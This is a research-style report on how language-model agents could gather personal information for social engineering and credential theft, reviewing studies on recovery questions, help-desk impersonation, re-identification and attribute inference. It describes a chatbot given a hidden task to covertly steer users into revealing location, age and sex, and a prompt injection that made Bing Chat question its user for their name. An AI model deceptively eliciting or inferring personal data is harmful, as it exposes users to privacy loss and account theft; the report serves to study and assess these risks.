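# How language-model agents could gather personal information before credential theft

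## What reconnaissance is and why it comes before credential theft

A credential is anything that proves a person's identity to a computer system, such as a password, a one-time code sent by text message, or a login token. A login token is data that a website stores in the browser so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Thieves want credentials because anyone who holds a working one can generally do whatever its owner can do.

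Reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target before an attack. The target may be a company's network or a person. For a person, the information may include where she works, who manages her, which services she uses, and the name of her first school. People have long done this research by hand. This report examines how much of it language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can do. It focuses on language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on such agents, contrasts them with earlier software agents, which followed predefined rules and adapted poorly to anything new. It lists social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving information or access, as one offensive use.

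### How thieves get credentials, and where research on the victim comes in

Much credential theft involves no study of the victim. Infostealers, a type of malware, copy saved passwords from whatever machines they infect. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes how brokers then package the stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware gangs, which use them to break in. Among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack. The credentials part of MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* notes that thieves also exploit reused passwords and collect login cookies from visitors to compromised websites through malicious code.

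Other credential thefts rely on deceiving a person. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain credentials or access, and spear phishing tailors those messages to one recipient. A pretext is a false story that makes an attacker's request seem reasonable, such as a caller's claim to be a colleague locked out of an account before a deadline.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly count of how breaches happen, covers more than 22,000 confirmed cases. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16%, by abusing credentials in 13% and by pretexting in 6%. Credential abuse had been the most common way in until this edition, and it still occurred at some point in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Knowledge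 of a particular person would matter most in the phishing and pretexting cases, but those percentages combine bulk messages with tailored ones, so they don't show how many breaches began with someone looking up an employee.

Research takes time, so attackers do not research everybody. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) describes spear phishing as more effective than generic phishing but also more expensive, since each campaign may target only a small group or even a single chief executive. If that is right, cheap automated research may mainly change which people are worth researching. Criminals who would never have spent an afternoon researching an accounts clerk might do so if it took only a few cents of computing.

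Reconnaissance helps an attacker in a few ways. A true detail, such as a manager's name or a recent conference, makes a pretext believable. Biographical facts may answer the questions some services ask before restoring access to an account. An impostor who knows enough about an employee may also get past the identity check at a company's help desk. Researchers have studied account-recovery questions with unusual care, partly because the companies that asked them held millions of the answers.

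### How guessable recovery answers are

Many websites once asked new users to choose a "secret question", such as their mother's maiden name, and later accepted the answer from anyone who had forgotten the password. Bonneau, Just and Matthews write in *What's in a Name?* (2010) that such a system is no safer than its answers are hard to guess. They had no large set of real answers, so they studied 270 million pairs of first and last names from Facebook instead. According to The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010), they concluded that an attacker with three attempts had a one in 80 chance of guessing the answer to a common question.

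Google had the real answers. In 2015 its researchers analysed hundreds of millions of them, together with millions of attempts by users to recover accounts. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, published the chances of success for an attacker who simply tries the most popular answers:

| Question | Users | Guesses allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
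| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean-speaking | 10 | 43% |

The most successful English guess was "pizza". *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), the source of these figures, found that real answers were even easier to guess than the distribution of surnames in the population would suggest, partly because some users lied. Of the users who admitted to giving a false answer, 37% had done so to make it harder to guess, but they tended to choose the same false answers, which made them easier to guess. The blog post gives the figure as 37% of people in general, which is a much larger claim, but the paper's wording is more reliable.

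These calculations all assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim except, roughly, a language or a country. They therefore describe what a thief can get without reconnaissance, and someone who has looked the victim up should do at least as well. An older experiment, which used the questions that Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and AOL were asking in March 2008, gives some idea of how much better. It paired account holders with people they knew. Acquaintances whom the holder would not have trusted with the password answered correctly 17% of the time, according to Dark Reading's *Study*, and among pairs who did trust each other the figure for Hotmail accounts was 28%. The name-guessing study used different questions, so comparing its one in 80 with 17% is crude, but the difference is in the expected direction.

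Asking two questions looks like an obvious repair. Google tried the idea on its data, though it never did this to real users. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of getting the city of birth and a 14.6% chance of getting the father's middle name. For both together the chance fell to 1%, which is just the product:

0.069 × 0.146 ≈ 0.010

Requiring both answers was harder on honest users, who remembered the two answers more than 79% and 74% of the time separately, but only 59% of the time together. Extra questions also help least against an attacker who has researched the target. Multiplying the chances of getting each answer right makes sense only if success on one question has no bearing on success on the other. That is a reasonable assumption for a stranger who is guessing, but not for someone who has found a family-history page with the father's full name and the town where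 the children grew up.

The best-known victim was Sarah Palin. In 2008, when she was a candidate for US vice-president, an intruder got into her Yahoo account by answering recovery questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues use the case as the example of a targeted attack in the slides for their Google paper. They also warn there against treating the guessing rates as rates of account theft, because most companies limit the number of attempts, and at Google a correct answer was not enough by itself to recover an account.

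The data are also old. The recovery attempts date from 2013, when Google was already steering people towards codes sent by text message or to a second email address. Users supplied the text-message codes more than 80% of the time, whereas 40% of Google's English-speaking US users could not recall their own secret answers. The numbers are best taken as evidence that facts someone shares with relatives, schools and social networks make poor proof of identity, whether a web form or a person asks for them.

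### The help desk

Companies need a way to restore access for employees who lose a phone or forget a password. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), citing a Microsoft investigation from March 2022, describes how the extortion group LAPSUS$ exploited this. Its members gathered detailed information about employees of the companies they were targeting. They then called the help desk, used that information to pose as legitimate users, and tried to gain access to privileged accounts, which have wide powers over a company's systems. Another criminal group, Scattered Spider, persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords as well as the tokens for multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many companies require in addition to a password.

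A reset of this kind does more damage than the theft of one password. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, an advisory from Okta, a company that sells login systems, describes a similar campaign. The attacker calls the help desk posing as an employee, asks for a password reset, and uses the new password to register their own second-factor device on the account. The attacker then holds both proofs of identity. The employee may never have received a suspicious message, in which case training them to spot phishing would not have helped.

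Cases like these show that the method works. Its success rate can't be estimated from them, because investigators write about intrusions that were discovered, and few reports cover callers who failed the identity check and hung up.

### Where reconnaissance sits in the ATT&CK catalogue

Most security teams take their names for such steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of what attackers have done, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics (an attacker's aims) and techniques (the means). The version for company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques as of 13 October 2026, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Reconnaissance is the first tactic in the layout, initial access is the third, and credential access comes later.

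MITRE defines the reconnaissance tactic broadly enough to include both scanning a company's internet addresses and reading its job advertisements. Two entries under this tactic directly concern people.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) covers employee names, email addresses, answers to security questions, details of how a company has set up multi-factor authentication, and credentials themselves. It cites Scattered Spider, which took employee names from earlier data breaches to use in social engineering. Another example is Star Blizzard, a group Western governments tie to Russian intelligence, which researched its targets' interests and their social and professional contacts to find ways of approaching them. All this happens outside the victim organisation's systems, beyond the reach of its controls, so MITRE can only advise limiting how much sensitive data is exposed.

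MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing for Information* (2020) covers messages and calls that try to get the target to hand over information. MITRE distinguishes it from ordinary phishing by its aim, which is to collect data from the victim rather than run malicious code on the victim's machine. The data are often credentials, so MITRE classifies some credential theft as reconnaissance. Placing reconnaissance before theft is therefore partly a convenience, because real campaigns alternate between the two. A first exchange may reveal a colleague's name, which makes the pretext for the next message more convincing, and that message may obtain a password.

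MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services*, a reconnaissance entry added in March 2026, describes attackers who use language models to gather public information about organisations and their staff, and to research business relationships that could support a pretext. It names the Iranian group APT42 and the North Korean group Kimsuky as users of this technique. MITRE warns that the targeted organisation cannot see much of this activity.

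### Three ways a model could contribute

A language model could help with reconnaissance by searching for personal information, inferring it, or eliciting it, and it matters which of these an experiment tested.

Searching means finding facts that someone has already published and putting them together. An employer's website gives a job title, a conference programme gives a talk and a photograph, and an old forum post gives an email address. The work is finding them all and making sure they belong to the same person. The typical mistake is to mix up two people with the same name.

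Inferring, or attribute inference, means deducing a personal fact from text that does not state it. Someone who complains about a particular tram line has probably revealed a city without naming it. The result is a guess, though it may be a very good one, and the person has no obvious item to delete. Inference fits the ATT&CK entries less neatly than searching does. The closest wording is in MITRE's new AI entry, which describes attackers using models to "synthesize, aggregate, and analyze" public information.

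Eliciting means drawing information out of a person through conversation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing for Information* gives the example of a fake recruiter who contacts an employee through social media or another outside service and builds rapport, which creates a plausible reason to ask about the company's systems. Because the attacker has to make contact, the target can grow suspicious or refuse to answer. The target has no such chance when the attacker only searches and infers, because the target never learns of it.

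An agent could do all of these in one run, but researchers have mostly tested them separately. A model's success at one is weak evidence about the others, because guessing a stranger's age from a few comments takes different skills from keeping a wary person talking.

### Precision, recall and click rate

Most of the experiments report their results in one of a few measures, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a company agrees to a test on 100 of its staff, 80 of whom have a public social-media profile. A system searches for profiles, names one for 50 people, and is right about 40 of them.

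Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right. If it names 50 profiles and 40 are right, its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of all the true cases that it finds. If there are 80 to find, its recall is 50%. Raising one usually lowers the other. With a more cautious setting, the system might name only 20 profiles and get 19 right, which raises precision to 95% but cuts recall to about 24%. Which matters more depends on the attacker's goal. Someone sending thousands of messages can tolerate wrong details, but one wrong answer may end a phone call to a help desk.

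Now the testers send a tailored message to the 50 people, and 10 of them follow the link. The click rate, the share of recipients who follow a link in a test message, is 20%. Perhaps 3 of the 10, or 6% of all recipients, then type a password into the test page. Whether those passwords would give access to an account depends on the company's login system, since phishing-resistant login methods don't work on a fake site. Malloy and Tegawende also point out that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a target's system.

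The 20% figure also doesn't show whether the personal details made any difference, because the testers sent nobody a generic message for comparison. Testers can attribute a high click rate to reconnaissance only if they send a generic version to a second group of similar people.

In simulated attacks, Verizon found a median click rate 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email. This is a relative increase, so if the email rate were 5%, the voice and text rate would be 7%, not 45%.

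To turn a public fact into a stolen credential, an attacker has to find the fact, attach it to the right person, build a story on it, get that person or a help desk to act on the story, and obtain a credential that still works. Each published study measures one of these steps, or at most a couple of adjacent ones. Google's researchers measured how often a guess matched an answer, and a phishing test measures how often people click. Multiplying one study's recall by another's click rate would not give the odds of a theft, because the people, models and years all differ, and the people a system finds most easily online may not be the most likely to click.

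## 1966 to 2022: automated conversation and profiling before capable language models

Programmers automated crude versions of several of these steps long before language models could hold a conversation. They first got people to confide in a machine, which was surprisingly easy.

### Getting people to talk

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program simply scanned each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence according to a rule attached to that word. It could answer a sentence beginning "I am" with "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the user's sentence. The largest keyword dictionary he had tried held about 50 words.

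Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role for ELIZA because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues who tried ELIZA began telling it about problems in their lives, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood none of it. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. These are anecdotes, with no record of how many people confided in ELIZA or what they disclosed.

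ELIZA would still have been nearly useless for reconnaissance. It could keep someone talking, but it could not steer the conversation towards a particular fact, such as an employer's name, or recognize that fact when it appeared.

Later researchers studied what makes people tell a computer more. Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) reports two experiments on getting intimate information from consumers. In the first, how likely people were to reveal it depended on reciprocity, where the computer gives information about itself before asking for any, and on the sequence of the exchange. The second produced evidence that an intimate exchange can change how people behave in later interactions.

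In *Knowing me, knowing you*, an online pilot study, some participants read personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions, while others went straight to the questions. The first group wrote significantly more about themselves, but their answers were not significantly more intimate. That might not matter to an attacker, who often wants ordinary facts such as a manager's name. Researchers studied reciprocal disclosure again in a 2025 chatbot trial.

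People may also open up when they think nobody is listening. In a 2014 conference paper, *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this with 239 people recruited through Craigslist. Each had a health-screening interview with a "virtual human", an animated interviewer that asked questions aloud, nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. Separately, they varied which was really in control. They then dropped failed sessions and participants who misidentified the controller, which left at most 145 people to analyse.

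Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Who was actually in control made no difference to either score. The paper reports the first effect as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about half that. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

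The paper used questionnaires to measure how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. A journal article by Lucas and colleagues seems to draw on the same experiment, since Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* gives the same number of recruits, 239. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports the journal article's finding that people disclosed more openly and honestly when told that they were speaking only to a computer.

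This advantage depends on people believing that no human is involved, so an attacker loses it if the program poses as a colleague or a lover.

In December 2007, the Australian antivirus company PC Tools warned about CyberLover, Russian software that simulated flirting in chat rooms. According to *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* (Fried, 2007), PC Tools said that the program could establish up to ten relationships in 30 minutes, that victims struggled to tell it from a real suitor, and that it compiled a report on each victim with a name, contact details and photographs.

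Much of this resembles the seller's own advertising. Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007) quotes the CyberLover website's claim that the program could chat up ten women at once and get their phone numbers without any of them noticing. InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* (2007) attributes the claim about speed to the program's creators, so PC Tools may have been repeating it.

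The reporting established that a website was advertising such a program, but neither Fried nor Reuters names a victim or describes an independent test. They also disagree about whether anyone was using it. PC Tools told Fried that it was already circulating in Russian forums, while the website told customers that it would go on sale the following February. A PC Tools vice-president admitted that the company had no exact statistics. Both the seller and the antivirus company stood to gain if the program sounded formidable. An employee of the website told Reuters that the program collected only what users were prepared to provide, which is still elicitation.

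### Friend requests and tailored links

On Facebook, a program could get personal data without holding a conversation. For *The Socialbot Network*, a 2011 paper from the University of British Columbia, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. Software controlled the accounts, which posted random quotations and sent friend requests. Users accepted 3,055 of the 8,570 requests, or just over a third.

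Acceptance depended heavily on having friends in common. The rate was 19.3% among people chosen at random and 54.6% among the friends of those who accepted, whom the accounts approached next. The "up to 80%" success rate in the paper's abstract applies only to people who shared many friends with the fake account.

Accepting a request exposed whatever a user showed to friends but hid from strangers. Among people who became friends with a fake account, the share whose details the researchers could see changed as follows:

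| Detail | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 3.5% | 72.4% |
| Email address | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Phone number | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| School | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| Current city | 25.4% | 42.9% |
| Employer | 2.8% | 4.0% |

A date of birth was one of the answers that let the intruder into Sarah Palin's email. The method revealed very little more about employers, though, so it would have done little to support a pretext about someone's work. It also exposed people who had not accepted a friend request. Among more than a million friends of those who had, the share with a visible date of birth rose from 4.5% to 53.8%.

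Boshmaf and colleagues found that Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts because users had flagged them as spam. The figures reflect the privacy settings of the time. The researchers deleted the data without testing whether it would help anyone steal a credential.

Five years later, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX automated the next step, writing a tailored message. Their program, described in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016), selected promising targets on Twitter from their profiles, found a word that each one used often, and had a neural network write a short post on that topic with a link. It sent the post at the hour when the user was usually most active. The test links led to Google's home page.

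In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) describe first testing their system on 90 people who were posting under the hashtag #cat. After two days, the click rate was between 30% and 66%. The range is wide because websites automatically check links for malware, and those checks were recorded as visits, just as human clicks were. About 30% of the visits came through Twitter's own link service, and the researchers took these to be human. Another 36% came from countries where they thought automated checks were unlikely. The lower figure, 27 people, is the safer estimate.

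*Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* also reports a two-hour contest between the program and a person. The program reached 819 users and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. The program got more than five times as many clicks, but its rate per message was slightly lower, at 34% against 38%. The slides from the 2016 talk of the same title list about 200 users for the person. That figure would lower the person's rate to roughly 25%, below the program's, though the program would still have reached far more users.

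The person was pasting ready-made messages, so the contest is weak evidence of how the program would compare with someone who had studied each target. The researchers also didn't send untailored posts from the same account to a comparable group. They compared their result with click rates of 5% to 14% in earlier bulk campaigns, but those were mostly by email, and Twitter users may have clicked more even without tailoring.

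Using Twitter also made flaws in the machine-written English less noticeable. An earlier program, Honey-Phish, wrote emails meant to trick phishers into clicking a link, but its 41 messages drew only 2 responses. Seymour and Tully note that its English was noticeably different from a person's, and they moved to Twitter partly because people there put up with broken English. An accounts clerk reading an email from a supposed colleague would probably have been less forgiving. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016) reported that there was no reason to think criminals were using a similar system when Seymour and Tully presented theirs.

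### Putting names to anonymous records

Re-identification (linking a nameless record or account to a named person) developed separately, mostly among researchers worried about medical and commercial data. Its best-known result comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used 1990 census data to estimate that postcode, sex and full date of birth together singled out 87% of the US population.

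The reason is that the combinations greatly outnumber the people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had five postcodes, so across two sexes and a century of birthdays there were

2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000

possible combinations for 54,805 registered voters. Sweeney bought the city's voter list for $20. It gave each voter's name alongside those three facts, and hospital records released without names often contained the same three. Anyone holding both could match them up. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, she used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

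Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation behind the 87% figure with the 2000 census and got 63%. A person can also be unique without appearing on any list that gives names. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reported a direct test on volunteers who had published their DNA through the Personal Genome Project. Sweeney's team named 241 of the 579 volunteers who had given all three facts, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Precision was therefore 97% and recall about 40%.

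A person's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would have to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record.

Their program compared a few known ratings and dates with every record and gave each record a score. Obscure films counted for more, with a weight of

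1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

so a match on a film with 100 ratings counted two and a half times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The program accepted the best record only if it beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it gave no answer, which sacrifices some recall for better precision.

Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records in the Netflix data, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov took these ratings and dates from the Netflix data itself, so the percentages show how distinctive the records were more than how easily an outsider could get the information. They thought an outsider could get it easily, and suggested that a chat with a colleague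 by the water cooler might be enough.

Their test with outside information was much smaller. They used public ratings from only a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, to respect the site's terms, and matched two of those users to Netflix records. Both matches were very strong, 28 and 15 standard deviations clear of the next candidate, but the researchers had no independent way to confirm them. They drew conclusions about one user's politics and made guesses about his religion from his Netflix record.

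Both methods needed structured data, meaning tables in which each column holds one kind of fact. Sweeney could match a voter to a patient because both tables had a column for date of birth. The Netflix program needed film titles, star ratings and dates. A forum post saying that its author turned 40 the week her town flooded could reveal her town and approximate date of birth, but neither method could use these facts until a person had read the post, worked them out and entered them in a table. Language models did much of this reading in re-identification tests published in 2026.

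### The price of a tailored attack

The usual view in 2022 was that tailoring an attack to one person took skilled human time, so attackers kept it for valuable targets. According to the Seymour and Tully slides from 2016, bulk phishing was mostly automated and succeeded 5% to 14% of the time, while spear phishing was "highly manual" and succeeded 45% of the time. Someone had to read about the target, choose a convincing detail, write a message in believable English and deal with any reply.

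Besides labour, Twitter's own controls were a constraint. The Twitter program needed no human writer, but it still selected its targets, favouring profiles with job titles such as "CEO", partly because Twitter would soon have closed an account that sent links to everyone. Seymour and Tully found that its biggest bottleneck was Twitter's cap on automated requests, which would have slowed a program that wrote better messages just as much.

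## 2023: inferring unstated facts from text and steering a chat towards them

By 2023, commercial chatbots could do the reading that Sweeney's method and the Netflix program had left to people. Privacy researchers who studied language models worried mostly about memorisation, in which a model repeats names, phone numbers or passages from its training text. Memorisation can expose only what that text contained. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Memorization* what a model could work out about a stranger from any text someone gave it.

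Their opening example is a Reddit comment about a nasty junction on the writer's commute, with a constant wait to make a hook turn. The comment names no place, but the hook turn, in which a driver turning right waits on the left of the road, is used mostly in Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, named the city and gave that reason. The researchers invented the comment, modelling it on real ones, to avoid exposing anyone. In another example, a writer in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is army recruit school, compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably a man.

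A year earlier, inferring personal traits from chat text had required much more data and access to the model. In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) took a chatbot built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained a second, smaller network on the numbers the chatbot computed internally for each remark. The second network picked the right trait, such as being a vegan, out of 4,332 possibilities 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always guessing the most common trait. An attacker using this method needed thousands of labelled remarks and access to the chatbot's internal numbers, neither of which was necessary with GPT-4.

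### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They chose the profiles at random but kept only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as those about particular cities. They looked for eight facts: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

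Two of the researchers read the profiles and wrote down every fact they could work out, rating each for certainty and difficulty. They produced 1,184 labels and kept the 1,066 they were at least fairly sure of. The researchers could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web in hard cases, but the nine models tested could do neither.

GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4's accuracy varied a good deal from fact to fact:

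| Fact | Labels | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

More than a quarter of the labels were for sex, which raises the overall figure because sex has only two options here. The unweighted average of the eight rows is 81%.

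"Right" in this table means that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' labels, since nobody asked the 520 users. Those labels seem fairly reliable. A second reader went over about a quarter of the data, and the two agreed on 222 of the 246 facts that both felt sure of. GPT-4 got 92.7% of those 222 right, so some of its apparent mistakes in the table may have come from doubtful labels.

A more serious limit is that the test scored GPT-4 only on facts for which a human labeler had already found a clue. Eight facts about each of 520 people would make 4,160 labels, but the study had only 1,066, about a quarter of that. The 85.5% is therefore closer to recall, measured against what a careful human reader would find, than to precision. An attacker who asked for all eight facts about everyone would also get guesses about the other three-quarters, and the study doesn't show how many of those would be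 wrong.

The readers put 311 of the 1,184 labels in the easiest class, where the writer more or less states the fact, for instance by mentioning being an entrepreneur. For five of the eight facts, the paper breaks down GPT-4's accuracy by difficulty. It fell from 85% in the easiest class to 69% in the hardest, which had only 13 labels. The second-hardest class was an exception, at 84%. In many of its cases, the human readers had to look up a detail, such as a local fare system that points to Vancouver, while GPT-4 could often answer without a search.

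Two checks in the appendices make the main result more believable. In one, GPT-4 guessed the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from a 2018 competition that had recorded the correct answers. It guessed correctly for 90% of them. The best competition entry, a specialised system trained on 3,000 users, had reached 82%, though on a different set of people. The other check tested whether models were just remembering old Reddit posts. When given the first part of each of 720 comments, the models the researchers could test reproduced almost none of the remaining text, except for well-known jokes, web addresses and similar material.

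The facts GPT-4 inferred are better suited to choosing a plausible pretext than to passing an identity check. City of birth was one of the recovery questions Google studied, and GPT-4 did well on place of birth, but that result is based on 41 labels, and a place label could be as broad as a country. An age counted as right if it was within five years, which is no use to an attacker who needs a date of birth. The researchers suggest that someone could combine inferred facts with voter records to put a name to an account, as Sweeney did with hospital data. They didn't try it, and the inferred facts were less exact than Sweeney's data. The list of eight facts also leaves out employers and managers, the details most useful for posing as a colleague.

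### What the reading cost

The two human readers worked about eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours between them. At $20 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,250. GPT-4 got through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The paper's claim that the model was 240 times faster comes from

112 × 60 / 27.5 ≈ 244

The speed comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers sent it eight profiles at a time. The model took 5 to 20 seconds per profile and the people averaged 13 minutes, so it would have been roughly 40 to 150 times faster if it had handled profiles one at a time. The people also spent time scoring each fact for certainty and difficulty, which an attacker wouldn't bother to do.

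Cost matters more here, because reading about the target was one of the jobs that had kept spear phishing expensive. A profile cost about $4.30 to read by hand and 4 cents with GPT-4, and Staab and colleagues note that newer versions of the model were soon a third of the price. For targets who had written a lot in public, the reading now cost almost nothing, although someone still had to collect the comments and connect the account to a person worth attacking. They also tested anonymisation software and counted how often models refused the task, and both results were discouraging.

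### A chatbot with a hidden task

An attacker who reads old posts is stuck with whatever the person happened to write. A chatbot can ask for more. Staab and colleagues set out formally how a malicious one would work. Its operator gives the model a pair of tasks, in instructions that the user never sees:

instructions = (public task, hidden task)

The public task might be to act as a helpful travel assistant, and the hidden one to find out where the user lives. Each round of the conversation then has three parts:

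1. The user sends a message.
2. The model writes a private response, visible only to the operator, with its current estimate of the facts it is after.
3. The model writes the public reply, which steers the conversation towards whatever would improve that estimate.

Each of the user's answers feeds into the next estimate. Unlike ELIZA, which only held a conversation, the chatbot also has a hidden task, and the scheme works only if the user never discovers it.

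Testing this on unsuspecting people would have raised serious ethical problems, so the researchers had GPT-4 play both the questioner and the users. They invented 20 user profiles and told the simulated users not to reveal their location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations, the questioner's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

All three numbers are between 26 and 30 points lower than GPT-4's results on Reddit, so the paper is generous in describing them as similar. Random guessing would also get the sex right half the time. The simulated users were told to keep quiet, which may explain much of the gap. The lack of a comparison with an ordinary chatbot that had no hidden task is harder to excuse, because without one we can't tell how much the steering added to what the simulated users would have revealed anyway. The sample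 was also small, with 224 conversations spread over only 20 profiles, or about 11 per profile.

An attacker might not need to run the chatbot. Earlier the same year, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could make Microsoft's Bing Chat question its own user to try to get their real name. The researchers played the user themselves and gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real users would answer.

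### When the user is a model

The 59.2% could be too high because the users were simulated. Real users might get bored or offended, close the window when a travel assistant asks an odd question, or lie about their age. The simulation also can't measure whether real users would become suspicious and discover the hidden task.

It could also be too low, because people give things away without noticing. The best evidence on this comes from a later simulation with newer models. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people who were talking to a chatbot about their troubles. They based each person on a real set of answers to a US health survey. They then compared the chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions, counting how many of 21 personal facts a model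 could find evidence for. The totals were almost identical, at 9.0 facts per simulated chat and 9.1 per real session, but the facts themselves were different:

| Fact | Simulated chats | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |

The simulated users talked about their symptoms but left out the incidental details that real people often mention, such as a husband or a school reunion. Some of the difference must come from the setting, since the real clients were in counselling and not typing to a chatbot. But the simulated users mostly withheld their age and sex, two of the three facts that GPT-4 had been trying to get in 2023. If the simulated users in that earlier test behaved the same way, real people would have given those two away more readily, provided they kept talking.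 This error may not cancel out the simulated users' lack of suspicion. Researchers ran trials with real people in 2025.

The counselling study also measured inference. GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, read the 240 chats and guessed about nine of the 21 facts per person. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time (precision), and it recovered 33% of each person's 21 facts (recall). It did worse on occupation (65%) than on most facts, and it could name the person's region in only one chat. The paper also reports that the right answer was among three guesses 94.3% of the time, but this overstates the model's ability because one of the facts, a distress score, had only three possible values. The chatbot in these conversations had no hidden task, so the results show roughly what a reader could learn from someone's ordinary request for support.

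### Later tests on text

Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit profiles, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't test newer models on them. Much of the later research has instead used invented comments from *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024). Language models wrote the 7,823 comments while playing 300 made-up people in Reddit-style discussions. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 18 models tested on inferring personal attributes from the comments, GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 76%. Within each family, newer and larger models did better.

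*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the substitute's invented users post less than real Reddit users, and more briefly. They also avoid stating facts outright, whereas real people sometimes do state them. Both differences make the task harder than it would be on real accounts. The 76% also comes from models that are now well out of date. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy also rises with general ability when models infer personal facts from images. The best models of late 2026 would therefore probably beat GPT-4's scores, but the size of the improvement is a guess.

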